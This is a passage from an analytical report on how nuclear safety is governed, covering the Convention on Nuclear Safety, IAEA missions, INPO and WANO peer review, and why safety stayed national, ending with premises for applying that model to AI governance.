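Participants have mixed views of the results. The Canadian staff called the peer review valuable, and they had looked through all 22 "good practices" identified at the 2026 meeting and found several interesting. They also found the process "not always robust", partly because countries sometimes draft their own Challenges. The parties have now commissioned a survey of how effective the process is, focusing on recent changes to it. The survey may well improve the meetings, but to find out whether the reviews make reactors safer, researchers would have to compare how quickly countries fix similar problems with and without a Challenge.

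### The 2026 review meeting

The tenth review meeting took place in Vienna from 13 to 24 April 2026. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) gives these figures:

| Participation in the 2026 review | Number |
|---|---|
| Parties to the Convention (97 states and Euratom, the European nuclear community) | 98 |
| Parties that attended | 87 |
| Parties that attended but gave no national presentation | 8 |
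| Parties that submitted no national report | 13 |
| Parties that submitted a report late | 11 |
| Parties that asked no written questions | 33 |
| Written questions submitted | 5,481 |
| Questions answered late | 156 |
| Questions left unanswered | 79 |

The absences are less serious than they look, because none of the 11 parties that stayed away has a nuclear power plant, and neither does any of the 13 that sent no report. Countries with large programmes took part and faced many more questions than average. France received over 240, according to the French regulator ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Bangladesh is a more worrying case, because it is building its first reactors and was one of three parties that did not respond to their written questions.

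About the same share of parties attended as at the previous meeting in 2023, when 81 of 91 took part, according to the yearbook article *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*. The 2023 meeting combined two reviews. The parties had cancelled the 2020 meeting because of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Convention's *Summary Report* (2023), so six years passed between meetings that the Convention requires at least every three years.

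The war in Ukraine raised a problem that peer review was not designed to solve. Russian forces have occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant since March 2022. The UK government argued in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that their presence prevents Ukraine's authorities from exercising effective regulatory control. The Convention assigns responsibility to the state with jurisdiction over a plant and provides no substitute regulator if that state loses control of the plant. The French regulator reported that much of the debate over the summary report concerned Ukraine. The version the parties accepted mentions "one Contracting Party" that could only partially fulfil its obligations, and the disagreeing statements are left to a separate report by the meeting's president.

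### IAEA standards and missions

Outside the review meetings, the IAEA influences national regulators mainly through its safety standards, which consist of a short set of fundamental principles, requirements, and detailed guides on how to meet those requirements. The Convention's obligations are based largely on an IAEA publication from 1993 (IAEA, 2024). The standards are advisory except in projects the agency assists, so other operators have to follow them only if national law or the regulator says so.

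Many national regulators adopt the IAEA standards. Sweden, for example, is revising its regulations to use them systematically and expects the remaining parts to take effect in 2027. Swedish operators will then have to follow rules that experts from many countries helped to write, although only the Swedish authorities can enforce them. The standards can therefore have a lot of practical influence without countries transferring any power to the IAEA.

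States can also invite the agency to send a team of experts. An Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) examines how the staff run a particular plant. The Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) examines the regulator and the laws behind it. Other missions cover narrower subjects, such as ageing equipment. One visited Sweden's Oskarshamn 3 reactor in October 2024 and identified 12 areas for improvement. Operators also review each other's plants through their own associations, which have separate ways of putting pressure on their members.

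The teams on these missions can learn more than readers of a national report because they can interview staff and observe the work, but they can only give advice. An IRRS team gave Canada four recommendations and 16 suggestions in 2019. A second team checked Canada's progress in June 2024 at the Canadian government's request, according to a press release distributed by Public (2024). Canada had done enough for the team to close two of the recommendations and ten of the suggestions, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

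Canada had dealt with 12 of the 20 points after five years, which is a respectable result for unenforceable advice. But a government that invites reviewers twice is probably more willing than most to listen to them. Canada's record is therefore a poor guide to how the process would work with governments that prefer not to know about their problems, which need not invite a mission at all.

### Warning and assistance after an accident

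States accepted firmer duties that apply once an accident has begun. They adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. It applies when radioactive material escapes, or is likely to, and may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The state where the accident happens must immediately notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then supply what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and the measures it is taking.

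The Soviet Union had not done this in 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radioactive contamination two days after the explosion, before Moscow had announced anything. The convention deals with that failure, but the state where the accident happens first judges whether the release could matter abroad. A government that wanted to delay could claim it expected no serious effects outside its borders. Other countries' radiation monitors are a useful check, though they can only detect a release once it has reached them.

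The companion treaty, the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, lets a state ask other states or the IAEA for help with an accident, even if the accident began elsewhere. States that receive a request must promptly say whether they can help and on what terms, but they do not have to help. The requesting state normally keeps overall control of the operation on its own territory, so the treaty gives foreign experts no right to take over a damaged reactor.

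Both treaties have a stronger dispute procedure than the Convention on Nuclear Safety. If consultation fails, either party can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them has opted out of this rule. Governments were evidently more willing to accept legal duties to warn others than legal duties about how they run their reactors.

### The attempt to tighten the rules after Fukushima

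The Fukushima accident forced more than 160,000 people to leave their homes, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015). The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) records that in December 2013 Switzerland proposed adding a paragraph to Article 18 of the Convention, which covers the design and construction of plants. Designers would have had to aim to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid long-term contamination outside the plant. States would also have had to use these aims to find improvements for existing reactors, so the proposal could have been very expensive.

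In April 2014 a majority of the parties agreed to discuss the amendment at a special diplomatic conference, according to *Switzerland achieves majority in favour of improving the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2014), a statement by the Swiss regulator ENSI. If the conference could not reach consensus, the amendment would need the votes of two-thirds of all parties, or about 52 of the 77 at the time. It would then take effect only after three-quarters of the parties, about 58, had ratified it, and it would bind only those that had.

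Diplomats told Reuters that Russia and the United States opposed the amendment (*U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*). Hibbs (2015) explains that countries with older reactors, especially the United States, worried that they would have to shut plants down. Under the ratification rule, Russia and the United States could each have stayed outside the amendment, but then the rules would not have changed for the largest exporter of reactors (Russia) or the largest producer of nuclear power (the United States). Hans Wanner, Switzerland's chief nuclear safety official, said the Swiss proposal failed because the major nuclear countries were unwilling to support it (Swissinfo, *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*).

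The conference met on 9 February 2015. Its president, the Argentine ambassador Rafael Grossi, who later headed the IAEA, had offered a declaration "as an alternative consensus outcome", the IAEA reported. The parties adopted it that day as the *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015). It calls for new plants to be designed with the goal of avoiding long-term contamination. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and timely improvements where reasonably practicable. It also asks states to take the IAEA standards into account in their national rules. The US envoy called it a political commitment, and it has no legal force of its own.

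The parties still report on the declaration's principles at each review meeting, and Sweden's 2026 review has a section on them. The section's only observation is that the Swedish report "addresses compliance" with the principles, which is much weaker than a finding that the plants meet them.

The declaration and the amendment may differ less in practice than the dispute suggests. An amended Article 18 would have relied on the same peer review as the rest of the Convention, and no international body could have closed a reactor for failing to meet it. The amendment might have had more effect within individual countries, since regulators, courts and campaigners in some of them could have cited a binding treaty obligation against an operator that refused to pay for improvements.

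### The European exception

European Union members had already accepted binding rules of this kind. A 2009 directive under the Euratom treaty, the EU states' nuclear treaty, requires each member to have a national safety framework and an independent regulator, and to give licence holders prime responsibility for safety. These requirements largely repeat the Convention. In July 2014 the EU amended the directive to add a safety objective similar to the one Switzerland was proposing. Plants first licensed for construction after August 2014 must meet this objective, and regulators must use it as a reference when they require reasonably practicable improvements to older plants.

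The directive also makes some peer review compulsory. Member states must examine a common technical subject together at least every six years, and the second review, in 2022 and 2023, dealt with fire protection. Each state must also invite an international review of its regulator and legal framework at least once every ten years. An IRRS mission, which is voluntary for countries outside the EU, can meet this requirement.

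The greatest difference is in enforcement. If a member state does not carry out the directive, the European Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines. Neither the Commission nor the court licenses reactors, though, and Commission officials cannot order an operator to shut down a plant. The Commission is likely to win a case about a missing law or a regulator that lacks independence. It would find it harder to prove that a national regulator was wrong to call a particular improvement impracticable, because the directive leaves that technical judgement mainly to the regulator.

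In a few cases, European states have got another country to close its reactors by bargaining over EU membership. Lithuania, for example, had to promise to close its two reactors at Ignalina, which were the same basic type as those at Chernobyl, to join the EU. It shut down the second at the end of 2009, although the plant had supplied most of the country's electricity.

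## Industry peer review through WANO and INPO

Nuclear operators also inspect one another. Engineers from other companies spend about two weeks inside a plant, so they see far more than the officials who review national reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The visiting engineers have no legal power to require changes, but plants in the United States still have strong reasons to act on their criticism, because ignoring it can bring consequences from other chief executives, an insurer and the regulator.

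### Two accidents and two associations

US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission on the accident had concluded that meeting government regulations did not guarantee safety, and that the industry should also set and police its own standards. Every company licensed to build or run a US nuclear power plant has belonged to INPO ever since. INPO's own account in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* lists 22 members, about 305 permanent staff and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. INPO also expected to borrow some 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025.

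The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) does similar work worldwide. Operators launched it in Moscow in May 1989, three years after Chernobyl. It now has more than 125 members with more than 460 reactors, according to WANO. INPO runs WANO's regional centre in Atlanta, which also serves plants in countries such as Canada, South Africa and China.

WANO's reviews began as a voluntary experiment. Its first team visited the Paks plant in Hungary in 1992, and Nuclear Engineering International reported later that decade that WANO aimed to review only half its plants by 2000. WANO began requiring members to host reviews in 2006, 17 years after its founding.

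### A WANO review from start to finish

WANO sent 27 experts from ten countries, including Brazil, Iran and Ukraine, to the Kursk plant in western Russia for a two-week review, according to Rosatom's *WANO Peer Review Started at Kursk NPP*. Teams more often have 18 to 25 members. Before arriving, they study information about the plant and form a preliminary assessment, which they then check on site.

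The reviewers compare what they see with common standards that WANO and INPO publish together. The areas they review include maintenance, radiation protection, fire protection, training, leadership and whether staff put safety first. They watch a control-room crew deal with a simulated emergency and, if the timing allows, observe refuelling, a start-up or an emergency drill.

Peer review teams do not judge a plant's design or recommend changes to it (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). A team might well notice that the crew is slow to start a backup generator, but it would not normally tell the owner that the generator is in the wrong place.

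WANO gives the operator a report on the plant's strengths and the areas it should improve. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the operator's chief executive also receives a number that ranks the plant's performance. When INPO visits a US plant, it uses a scale of 1 to 5 and tells the chief executive the result at a closing meeting. INPO's team often adds impressions it cannot yet support with firm evidence, to try to catch problems early.

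WANO does not publish its peer review reports. INPO's members may not share their reports with outsiders or use INPO information for competitive advantage, and INPO expects them to avoid bringing its documents into lawsuits.

WANO repeats the review every four years and checks progress after two. Between visits, it monitors plant data to decide how much attention the plant needs. In the United States, the basic team for the two-year visit may be only four people, with more added if the plant's performance is slipping. INPO also reviews the companies' head offices every six years, because budget and staffing decisions made there affect safety at the plant.

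### Why operators listen

The best-known explanation comes from Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which is based on more than a hundred interviews. In Rees's account, many utilities before Three Mile Island ran their reactors much as they ran coal plants, with little appreciation of the extra danger. They learned from the accident that the public would not distinguish carefully between good and bad operators. A company could run its own reactors perfectly and still lose them because of another company's mistake. Each company therefore had a reason to care how the others behaved, and to let them inspect its own plants. On the fortieth anniversary of Chernobyl, WANO (2026) likewise said that an event at any one plant affects the entire industry.

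Rees calls the resulting system communitarian regulation. Managers come to regard the shared standards as a professional duty, and their peers put pressure on those who fall short. Much of this pressure is on chief executives. INPO has announced the best and worst performers at an annual meeting of the industry's top executives, where a poor grade is very embarrassing. If a plant's managers resist its advice, INPO can go to their chief executive and then to the company's board. As a last resort, it can suspend the company's membership.

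Poor grades can also raise a utility's insurance premiums, because INPO sends its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own collectively. US rules require reactor owners to insure against the cost of cleaning up their plant after an accident, so they cannot avoid higher premiums by going uninsured. The size of the effect is much less clear, because the grades are confidential.

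The NRC, which can shut a plant down, stands behind this system. If INPO finds that a company has broken federal rules, it asks the company to report the violation, and if the company does not, INPO makes sure the NRC hears about it. A manager who ignores INPO may therefore soon have to deal with the NRC, which can give orders.

Operators might also follow INPO's advice because it is profitable. In Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), INPO executive Jeff Place put the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million. If INPO's 22 members paid its whole budget, the average bill would be $5 million a year. A member that avoided one such shutdown every two years would recover that amount, whatever happened to the industry's reputation. Many failures that could lead to an accident also interrupt production, which makes self-regulation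 much easier than it would be if safety only cost money.

### Three cases that test Rees's account

Peer pressure worked slowly at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had spent years pressing the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, to improve it. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left within months. INPO probably helped to force them out, but only after the regulator had closed the plant. The case fits Rees's full account, which gives the NRC an important part, better than the simple version in which companies police each other because they share a reputation.

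The damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is harder to reconcile with Rees's optimism. In 2002 workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. By then INPO had been evaluating plants for over 20 years. Later investigations concluded that the owner and the NRC could have prevented the damage by following established procedures. In 2003 INPO started a programme of special visits to look for such leaks. The owner evidently neglected a serious problem despite the industry's shared interest in avoiding accidents, and its peers did not catch it in time.

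New companies are a third test. An accident at a start-up's reactor would presumably hurt the whole industry, so on Rees's reasoning both the start-up and the rest of the industry should want the start-up in INPO. Yet Camacho reported that by April 2026 only one of nine companies in a US government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme. Another hoped to join within the year, and several said membership was possible. Some of the reluctance is reasonable, since many of these firms have only designs on paper and INPO developed its methods for large conventional reactors. A start-up also has less to lose than a utility that already earns money from ten reactors.

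Some critics think INPO is too strict. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that it has become a bureaucratic monopoly that is controlled by the big utilities and ignores cost. If established companies can write expensive standards for their future competitors, a newcomer's refusal to join may have little to do with carelessness. INPO says it is adapting its training accreditation for newcomers and has invited them to join an advisory committee.

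### How much safer the plants became

At the end of 2024, the median US plant was available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output, according to INPO. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates were near record lows. But emergency shutdowns had increased in late 2023 and early 2024, after two record-low years.

INPO also wants to halve the number of "consequential events" by 2030. It regards these events as possible precursors of more serious ones. In January 2025 it wrote that this goal was proving challenging, but a year later Place said in Gallier's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the industry had beaten its annual target every year. Both statements could be true if the annual targets leave most of the reduction to later years, but outsiders cannot easily check.

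INPO appears to judge plants more harshly than the NRC does. Place said that slightly under 70% of stations were in the category that needs the least attention, which leaves about 30% needing more. Davies (2026) reported in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* that the NRC placed five of 95 reactors in the second of its five performance categories for 2025, which means extra inspections. The figures are not strictly comparable, because INPO compares plants with the best practice and the NRC checks compliance with the law.

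It is much harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled its effects in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. These measure reliability, which is only a rough guide to meltdown risk. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits the utilities, the NRC and a change in regulatory methods as well as INPO. These influences overlapped, and no comparable group of US plants operated without INPO.

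US reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. It rules out, with 95% confidence, only meltdown rates above about three in 4,500 reactor-years, or one in 1,500. At that rate, a fleet of 95 reactors would have a meltdown about every 16 years. The true rate may be far lower, but the accident record alone cannot show that.

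### What WANO changed after Fukushima

By 2010 WANO had reviewed almost every commercial plant in the world, so its teams had probably visited Fukushima Daiichi before the 2011 accident. The tsunami was higher than the plant's defences and flooded backup power equipment in low-lying rooms. The height of the defences and the location of the equipment were both weaknesses in the plant's design, so a crew could have done well in a WANO review and still been unable to keep the reactors cool.

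WANO set up a commission in April 2011 that led to 12 projects. In *Safety seven years on*, Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, wrote that the organization had learned to help limit the damage from accidents as well as prevent them. Reviewers now examine a plant's emergency preparations, and WANO has a plan for supporting a member in a crisis. It also shortened the interval between reviews from six years to four, introduced the numerical rankings, and extended reviews of head offices to all members.

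These changes should help operators respond better when equipment fails. WANO's reviewers also look at basic design information as background, but they still leave the height of a sea wall to the owner and the national regulator. A plant in a country with a weak regulator could therefore have the same kind of flaw today.

### The dispute over confidentiality

In 1985 a panel of industry leaders that had reviewed INPO's work recommended publishing the names of the best plants and of those that needed special attention. This was the only one of the panel's recommendations that the industry did not accept. In 1992 the US National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, also called for publicly identifying plants that performed poorly year after year, and for threatening them with the loss of their insurance. A group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader spent nine years in court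 trying to obtain INPO reports held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It lost in 1993, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Critics worry that secrecy protects weak operators, because nearby residents and investors cannot put pressure on a company over a poor grade they have never seen. At Peach Bottom, INPO had spent years trying to persuade managers in private, and public criticism might have worked sooner.

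INPO defends the confidentiality of its reviews on the grounds that reviewers depend on frank conversations with staff. A technician who has skipped a test is more likely to admit it if the remark will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. If their reviews were public, reviewers would probably also stop sharing tentative impressions with chief executives. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists confidentiality among the things that hold members to account, along with grades and insurance rates.

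This is a good argument for keeping interviews and detailed findings private, but a weaker one for hiding the grades. The 1985 panel wanted to publish only names. Even that could do some harm, since a company facing public disgrace would have more reason to hide problems and dispute its grade. The owner of the Columbia plant in Washington state disclosed its low ranking in 2010, but one case doesn't show how staff everywhere would react.

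The reports are also not fully secret in the United States. The insurer receives them and NRC staff can read them at the plants, so organizations with power over a weak operator can learn about its problems. In other countries, the case for confidentiality depends on whether the regulator has similar access and is willing to use it.

### Where industry review has worked

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a US presidential commission wanted the offshore oil industry to create its own version of INPO. Its co-chairman William Reilly said the body should be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). The commission thought oil companies shared a reputation much as nuclear operators did, but Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* noted that oil companies would worry about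 exposing proprietary information.

Most US utilities had regional monopolies in 1979, so they lost little by sharing their maintenance practices with each other. INPO reports that its members still share safety information even where they now compete to sell electricity. However, INPO needs non-disclosure agreements with some reactor start-ups before it can discuss their designs. AI companies might find such openness even harder, because they compete directly on the technology that reviewers would have to examine.

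It also helped INPO that US nuclear operators ran similar reactors and could usually recognise good practice. A serious accident had just frightened them, and all of them joined. They funded INPO but gave it enough independence to criticise them, and it does not lobby for nuclear power.

WANO has had less to work with than INPO. Its members share a reputation across borders, but they answer to different regulators and insurers. Gallier reported that several utilities moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre because of the war in Ukraine, and US export controls have reduced what INPO can share with WANO.

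The US peer review system may now lose some of the regulator's support. NRC chairman Ho Nieh told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and he has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections. Fewer inspections may be reasonable while plants are performing well. But Peach Bottom's managers resisted INPO until the NRC shut their plant, and with fewer inspections the NRC may take longer to notice a similar case.

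## Why inspection became international and safety stayed national

The IAEA's founders gave the same inspectors responsibility for safety and safeguards, and expected the agency's safety standards to apply much more widely than they did. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), the founders assumed that countries would get most of their nuclear supplies through the agency. Each project it supplied would have had to follow its safety standards, so the standards would have been binding in much of the world.

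Countries mostly dealt with nuclear suppliers directly rather than through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Between 1959 and 1961, the IAEA's Board of Governors separated safeguards inspections from safety checks. It allowed up to two safety inspections a year at projects the agency assisted, but the agency never formally appointed a safety inspector and its staff made only a few visits. In 1976 the Board replaced these inspections with advisory missions that needed the state's agreement. By then the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had made safeguards compulsory for most of its members.

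The division of labour took about 20 years to develop. Anyone who wants to copy it for AI needs to know why it came about, because only some of the possible reasons would apply to AI.

### Testing the explanations

The main reason is probably that governments have a stronger incentive to prevent accidents than to prevent diversion. A meltdown hurts a country's own citizens, land and electricity supply, so its government has good reason to prevent one. Secretly diverting nuclear material could give the same government a weapon, while other countries bear much of the danger. Outsiders can therefore trust a government more on safety than on diversion.

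Nuclear security fits this explanation. A gang could steal plutonium in one country and use it in another, yet *AI Nuclear Security and the International Legal Framework* (2025), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, describes security as "a solely national responsibility". The danger to other countries has not been enough to bring in compulsory inspection. Governments have demanded inspection mainly when they suspect the state itself, and a state normally wants to prevent theft.

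But a government can have a good incentive to prevent accidents and still lack the competence to do so. Most of the damage from Fukushima fell on Japan, which had every reason to avoid it. In its 2010 report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS), the government claimed that "Japan has ensured implementation of the CNS". Hibbs concludes that Japan had apparently not upheld the Convention's standards.

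Another explanation is that inspectors can measure plutonium, while safety requires judgement. Laboratories should roughly agree on how much plutonium a container holds, but engineers may disagree about how high a plant's sea wall should be, because the answer depends on how rare a tsunami the plant must survive and how much the owner should spend.

This made binding safety rules harder to write. When the IAEA began work on a large set of reactor safety codes in 1974, some Western European experts suspected a disguised attempt to impose US standards on the French and German industries. Fischer calls the suspicion unfounded. The Convention on Nuclear Safety later left out the codes, partly because its drafters expected the codes to change often and did not want to fix them in a treaty.

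Although safety depended on judgement, governments still let foreign experts into their plants. By the end of 1995, the IAEA's operational safety teams had reviewed 69 nuclear power plants in 28 countries. Among the agency's members with operating power reactors, only Belgium, India and Kazakhstan had not received a team. Replies from 47 states in 1987 showed that their regulators generally followed the basic concepts of the IAEA codes. Experts could evidently agree on a good deal, but most governments still wanted what they agreed on to be advisory.

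The same visits suggest that trade secrets were not the deciding reason safety stayed national. Secrecy delayed the IAEA's global system for reporting incidents at nuclear plants, apparently because a bad record could embarrass a manufacturer or operator. But the agency opened the system to all its members in 1983, and almost every country with nuclear power eventually joined. Safeguards inspectors also enter commercial plants, under rules that protect sensitive processes.

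Governments seem to have cared more about who makes the final decision. In the mid-1990s Lithuania got about 83% of its electricity from nuclear power, so a foreign official with the authority to close its reactors could have cut off most of its electricity. An honest government gives up much less by letting an inspector count its plutonium.

Sovereignty had also shaped the negotiations from the start. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French chemist who helped negotiate the IAEA Statute, describes them in the IAEA's volume of personal reflections, *International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own and run all dangerous nuclear operations, and would presumably also have been responsible for preventing accidents. The Soviet Union rejected international ownership but later accepted the idea of periodic inspections. Inspection was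 thus a compromise for governments that would not give up their plants.

Suppliers then gave other countries a reason to accept inspection. In 1954 the US government relaxed its nuclear laws so that it could share materials and know-how with countries that promised to use them only for peaceful purposes. This explains how inspection spread, but it does not fully explain why safety stayed national, since suppliers could have insisted on safety inspections too. They probably cared less about safety because the customer would suffer most from an accident, so this explanation depends partly on the one about incentives.

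The order of events also mattered. France tested a nuclear weapon in 1960 and China in 1964, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 pushed the United States and the Soviet Union toward arms control. States negotiated the NPT before any major accident at a civilian power plant. By the time of Three Mile Island in 1979, the main nuclear countries already had their own regulators and large industries to protect. Klaus Stadie of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency told a conference in 1991 that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl might not have happened if governments had created an international safety body 35 years earlier.

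He may be right, but governments had many later chances to change course:

| Year | Occasion | What states decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | The IAEA begins its reactor safety codes | The Board makes them recommendations |
| 1976 | The Board revises its safety inspection rules | Advisory missions replace inspections |
| 1979 | The IAEA's head proposes treaties on accident warnings and assistance | The Board prefers guidelines |
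| 1986 | Several countries seek binding safety rules after Chernobyl | States agree only on warnings and assistance |
| 1992–94 | States draft the Convention on Nuclear Safety | They leave out the IAEA codes |
| 2011 | Russia and Switzerland propose compulsory IAEA reviews and standards | China, India, the United States and others refuse |
| 2015 | Switzerland's amendment reaches a conference | States adopt the non-binding Vienna Declaration |

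Seven decisions over four decades all left safety under national control. Chance is a poor explanation for that pattern, though it may explain why safeguards came first.

### Why Chernobyl did not change the arrangement

Chernobyl is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that states can manage nuclear safety on their own. Governments set such different limits for food contaminated by its fallout that one country might reject strawberries that another considered safe. The Dutch government, which had been about to choose sites for 2,000 to 4,000 megawatts of new reactors, postponed the decision indefinitely after the accident.

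The Soviet Union also suffered terribly from the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which it could have made less likely. Accidents at Leningrad in 1975 and at another Chernobyl reactor in 1982 had already revealed major weaknesses in this type of reactor. In 1983 engineers discovered at Ignalina, in Lithuania, a flaw in the control rods' design that probably contributed to the disaster three years later. The Soviet authorities did little or nothing about these defects.

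Lodewijk van Gorkom, the Dutch ambassador to the IAEA at the time, describes the aftermath in the same IAEA volume. Within weeks, Hans Blix, the agency's head, proposed more binding safety rules, and the Soviet Union also made far-reaching proposals. Experts drafted the treaties on warnings and assistance in only three weeks in August 1986. But when the agency's members met in September, important nuclear countries insisted that safety itself remain an exclusively national responsibility. In 1988 the United States, France and other major nuclear powers refused to co-sponsor a modest Dutch resolution on safety and insisted on changing the word "priority" to "emphasis".

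Van Gorkom wanted binding rules, so he was not a neutral observer, but Fischer describes a similar reluctance. Iraq's secret weapons programme led states to approve the Additional Protocol on safeguards, whereas after Chernobyl they gave the IAEA more money for a time and asked it for more advice on safety.

One reason may be that the Soviet Union bore most of the severe damage. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people in 1986 and a further 210,000 after 1990. An international conference in 1996 estimated that the Chernobyl accident would eventually cause about 6,600 fatal cancers among the 7.1 million residents of the contaminated areas. Elsewhere in Europe, the highest regional average dose was 1.2 millisieverts over 70 years, half the dose people receive from natural sources in one year. Because so many people received these small doses, the total harm abroad could still be considerable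 if harm is proportional to dose, as the IAEA assumes in its standards.

Western governments also paid for safety improvements at Soviet-designed reactors to reduce their own risk without accepting rules for their own plants. Sweden, for example, took a particular interest in Ignalina, across the Baltic Sea. The work was often slow and short of money, but it left Western regulators in control of Western reactors.

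After Fukushima, too, governments considered what new rules would cost at home. Hibbs reports that the European countries that supported the Swiss amendment had been making their operators upgrade old plants for years. The United States had required fewer expensive changes, so its operators stood to pay more under the amendment.

### How much risk would a self-interested state accept?

A simple model shows how the cross-border share of the damage affects this choice. Suppose an accident would do total damage *D*, and the state where it happens would bear a share *s* of it. The state spends *x* on safety, which lowers the probability of an accident:

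*p*(*x*) = *p*₀e^(−*kx*)

Here *p*₀ is the probability with no safety spending, and *k* measures how effective the spending is. The formula assumes that each extra million dollars removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. A state that counts only its own losses chooses *x* to minimise its total expected cost:

*x* + *p*(*x*)*sD*

It keeps spending until one more dollar would save it exactly one dollar in expected damage. This happens when *kp*(*x*)*sD* = 1, so the state accepts an accident probability of

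*p* = 1/(*ksD*)

If a state counted everyone's losses, *s* would be 1 and it would accept a risk of only 1/(*kD*), which is the best level for the world. A self-interested state accepts 1/*s* times that risk, so it accepts twice the best level if it bears half the damage and 50 times the best level if it bears 2%.

Suppose, for illustration, that an accident would cost $200 billion and that every $100 million spent on safety halves the probability of an accident over the life of the plant.

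| Share of damage the state bears | Accident probability it accepts | Spending below the world's optimum | Net expected cost to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,386 | None | None |
| 50% | 1 in 693 | $100 million | $44 million |
| 2% | 1 in 28 | $564 million | $6.5 billion |

The last column is the extra expected damage minus what the state saves on safety. When the share *s* is 50%, the world loses $44 million per plant, and governments could reasonably decide that this is too little to justify giving up control of their reactors. At 2%, the loss is almost 150 times larger, although the shortfall in safety spending is less than six times larger. The case for binding international rules gets much stronger as *s* falls. If *s* was fairly high at Chernobyl, the model helps explain why governments did not change the arrangement.

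The model assumes that the government is a single actor that knows the risks, which was clearly untrue in the Soviet Union and Japan. A government that underestimates the damage by a factor of ten will accept ten times too much risk, even if it would bear all the damage itself. The model also leaves out that an operator may pay for only part of the harm it does to its own country, so the company's incentives can differ from the country's.

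The formula also omits several factors that could push the result either way. Neighbours can pay for improvements or threaten retaliation, which would make the state spend more. Competition with other countries could make it spend less if safety work delays a valuable technology. Emergency planning can reduce *D*. An international regulator would cost money and make mistakes. The formula also fails when *s* is so small that 1/(*ksD*) exceeds *p*₀, and the state then spends nothing.

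The model also does not describe diversion. A government that secretly builds a bomb expects to gain from it, so making it bear more of the damage from accidents would not deter it. Other countries need a way to find out what it is doing and a response that makes cheating unattractive.

### The argument for AI in five premises

Several writers have compared AI governance with the IAEA, but not all with the same division in mind. Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, discuss the agency's dual mission of promoting and controlling nuclear technology. That differs from the division between international inspection and national safety regulation, because a body could both promote and control AI whether or not it assessed the safety of AI systems. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, ask the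 broader question of which tasks belong at the international level.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, grades the IAEA model on six criteria from political theory, using a scale from "failing" to "strong". Rost rates the model "strong" for accountability because inspectors can take physical measurements and report a breach. Rost also rates it "strong" for subsidiarity, the principle of leaving decisions at the lowest level that can handle them well, because international authority covers verification while national authorities regulate safety and protect nuclear material.

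The other grades are lower. Legitimacy and resilience are "adequate". The ability of affected countries to contest the regime's decisions is "strained", and so is the regime's ability to correct violations, because states can leave the NPT and the Security Council's permanent members can block action. Rost acknowledges that the grades are one analyst's judgements. The history behind one of them is doubtful. Rost writes that the architecture was "explicitly designed for this allocation", but the IAEA's founders planned for international safety inspections too. The division may work well today, but its clarity doesn't show that anyone compared it with the alternatives and found it best.

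None of these works sets out a complete argument for giving AI the same division. The following version is a reconstruction from the nuclear case:

1. Failures of AI safety fall mainly on the state that regulates the system.
2. Inspectors can verify security without assessing safety.
3. There is something countable for them to inspect.
4. National regulators are able to carry the responsibility for safety.
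5. The states that matter will accept inspection.

If all five premises are true, AI governance should copy the nuclear division of labour. The first and fourth support leaving safety to national regulators, who would have both a reason and the ability to prevent accidents. The other three support an international inspectorate with a narrow mandate.

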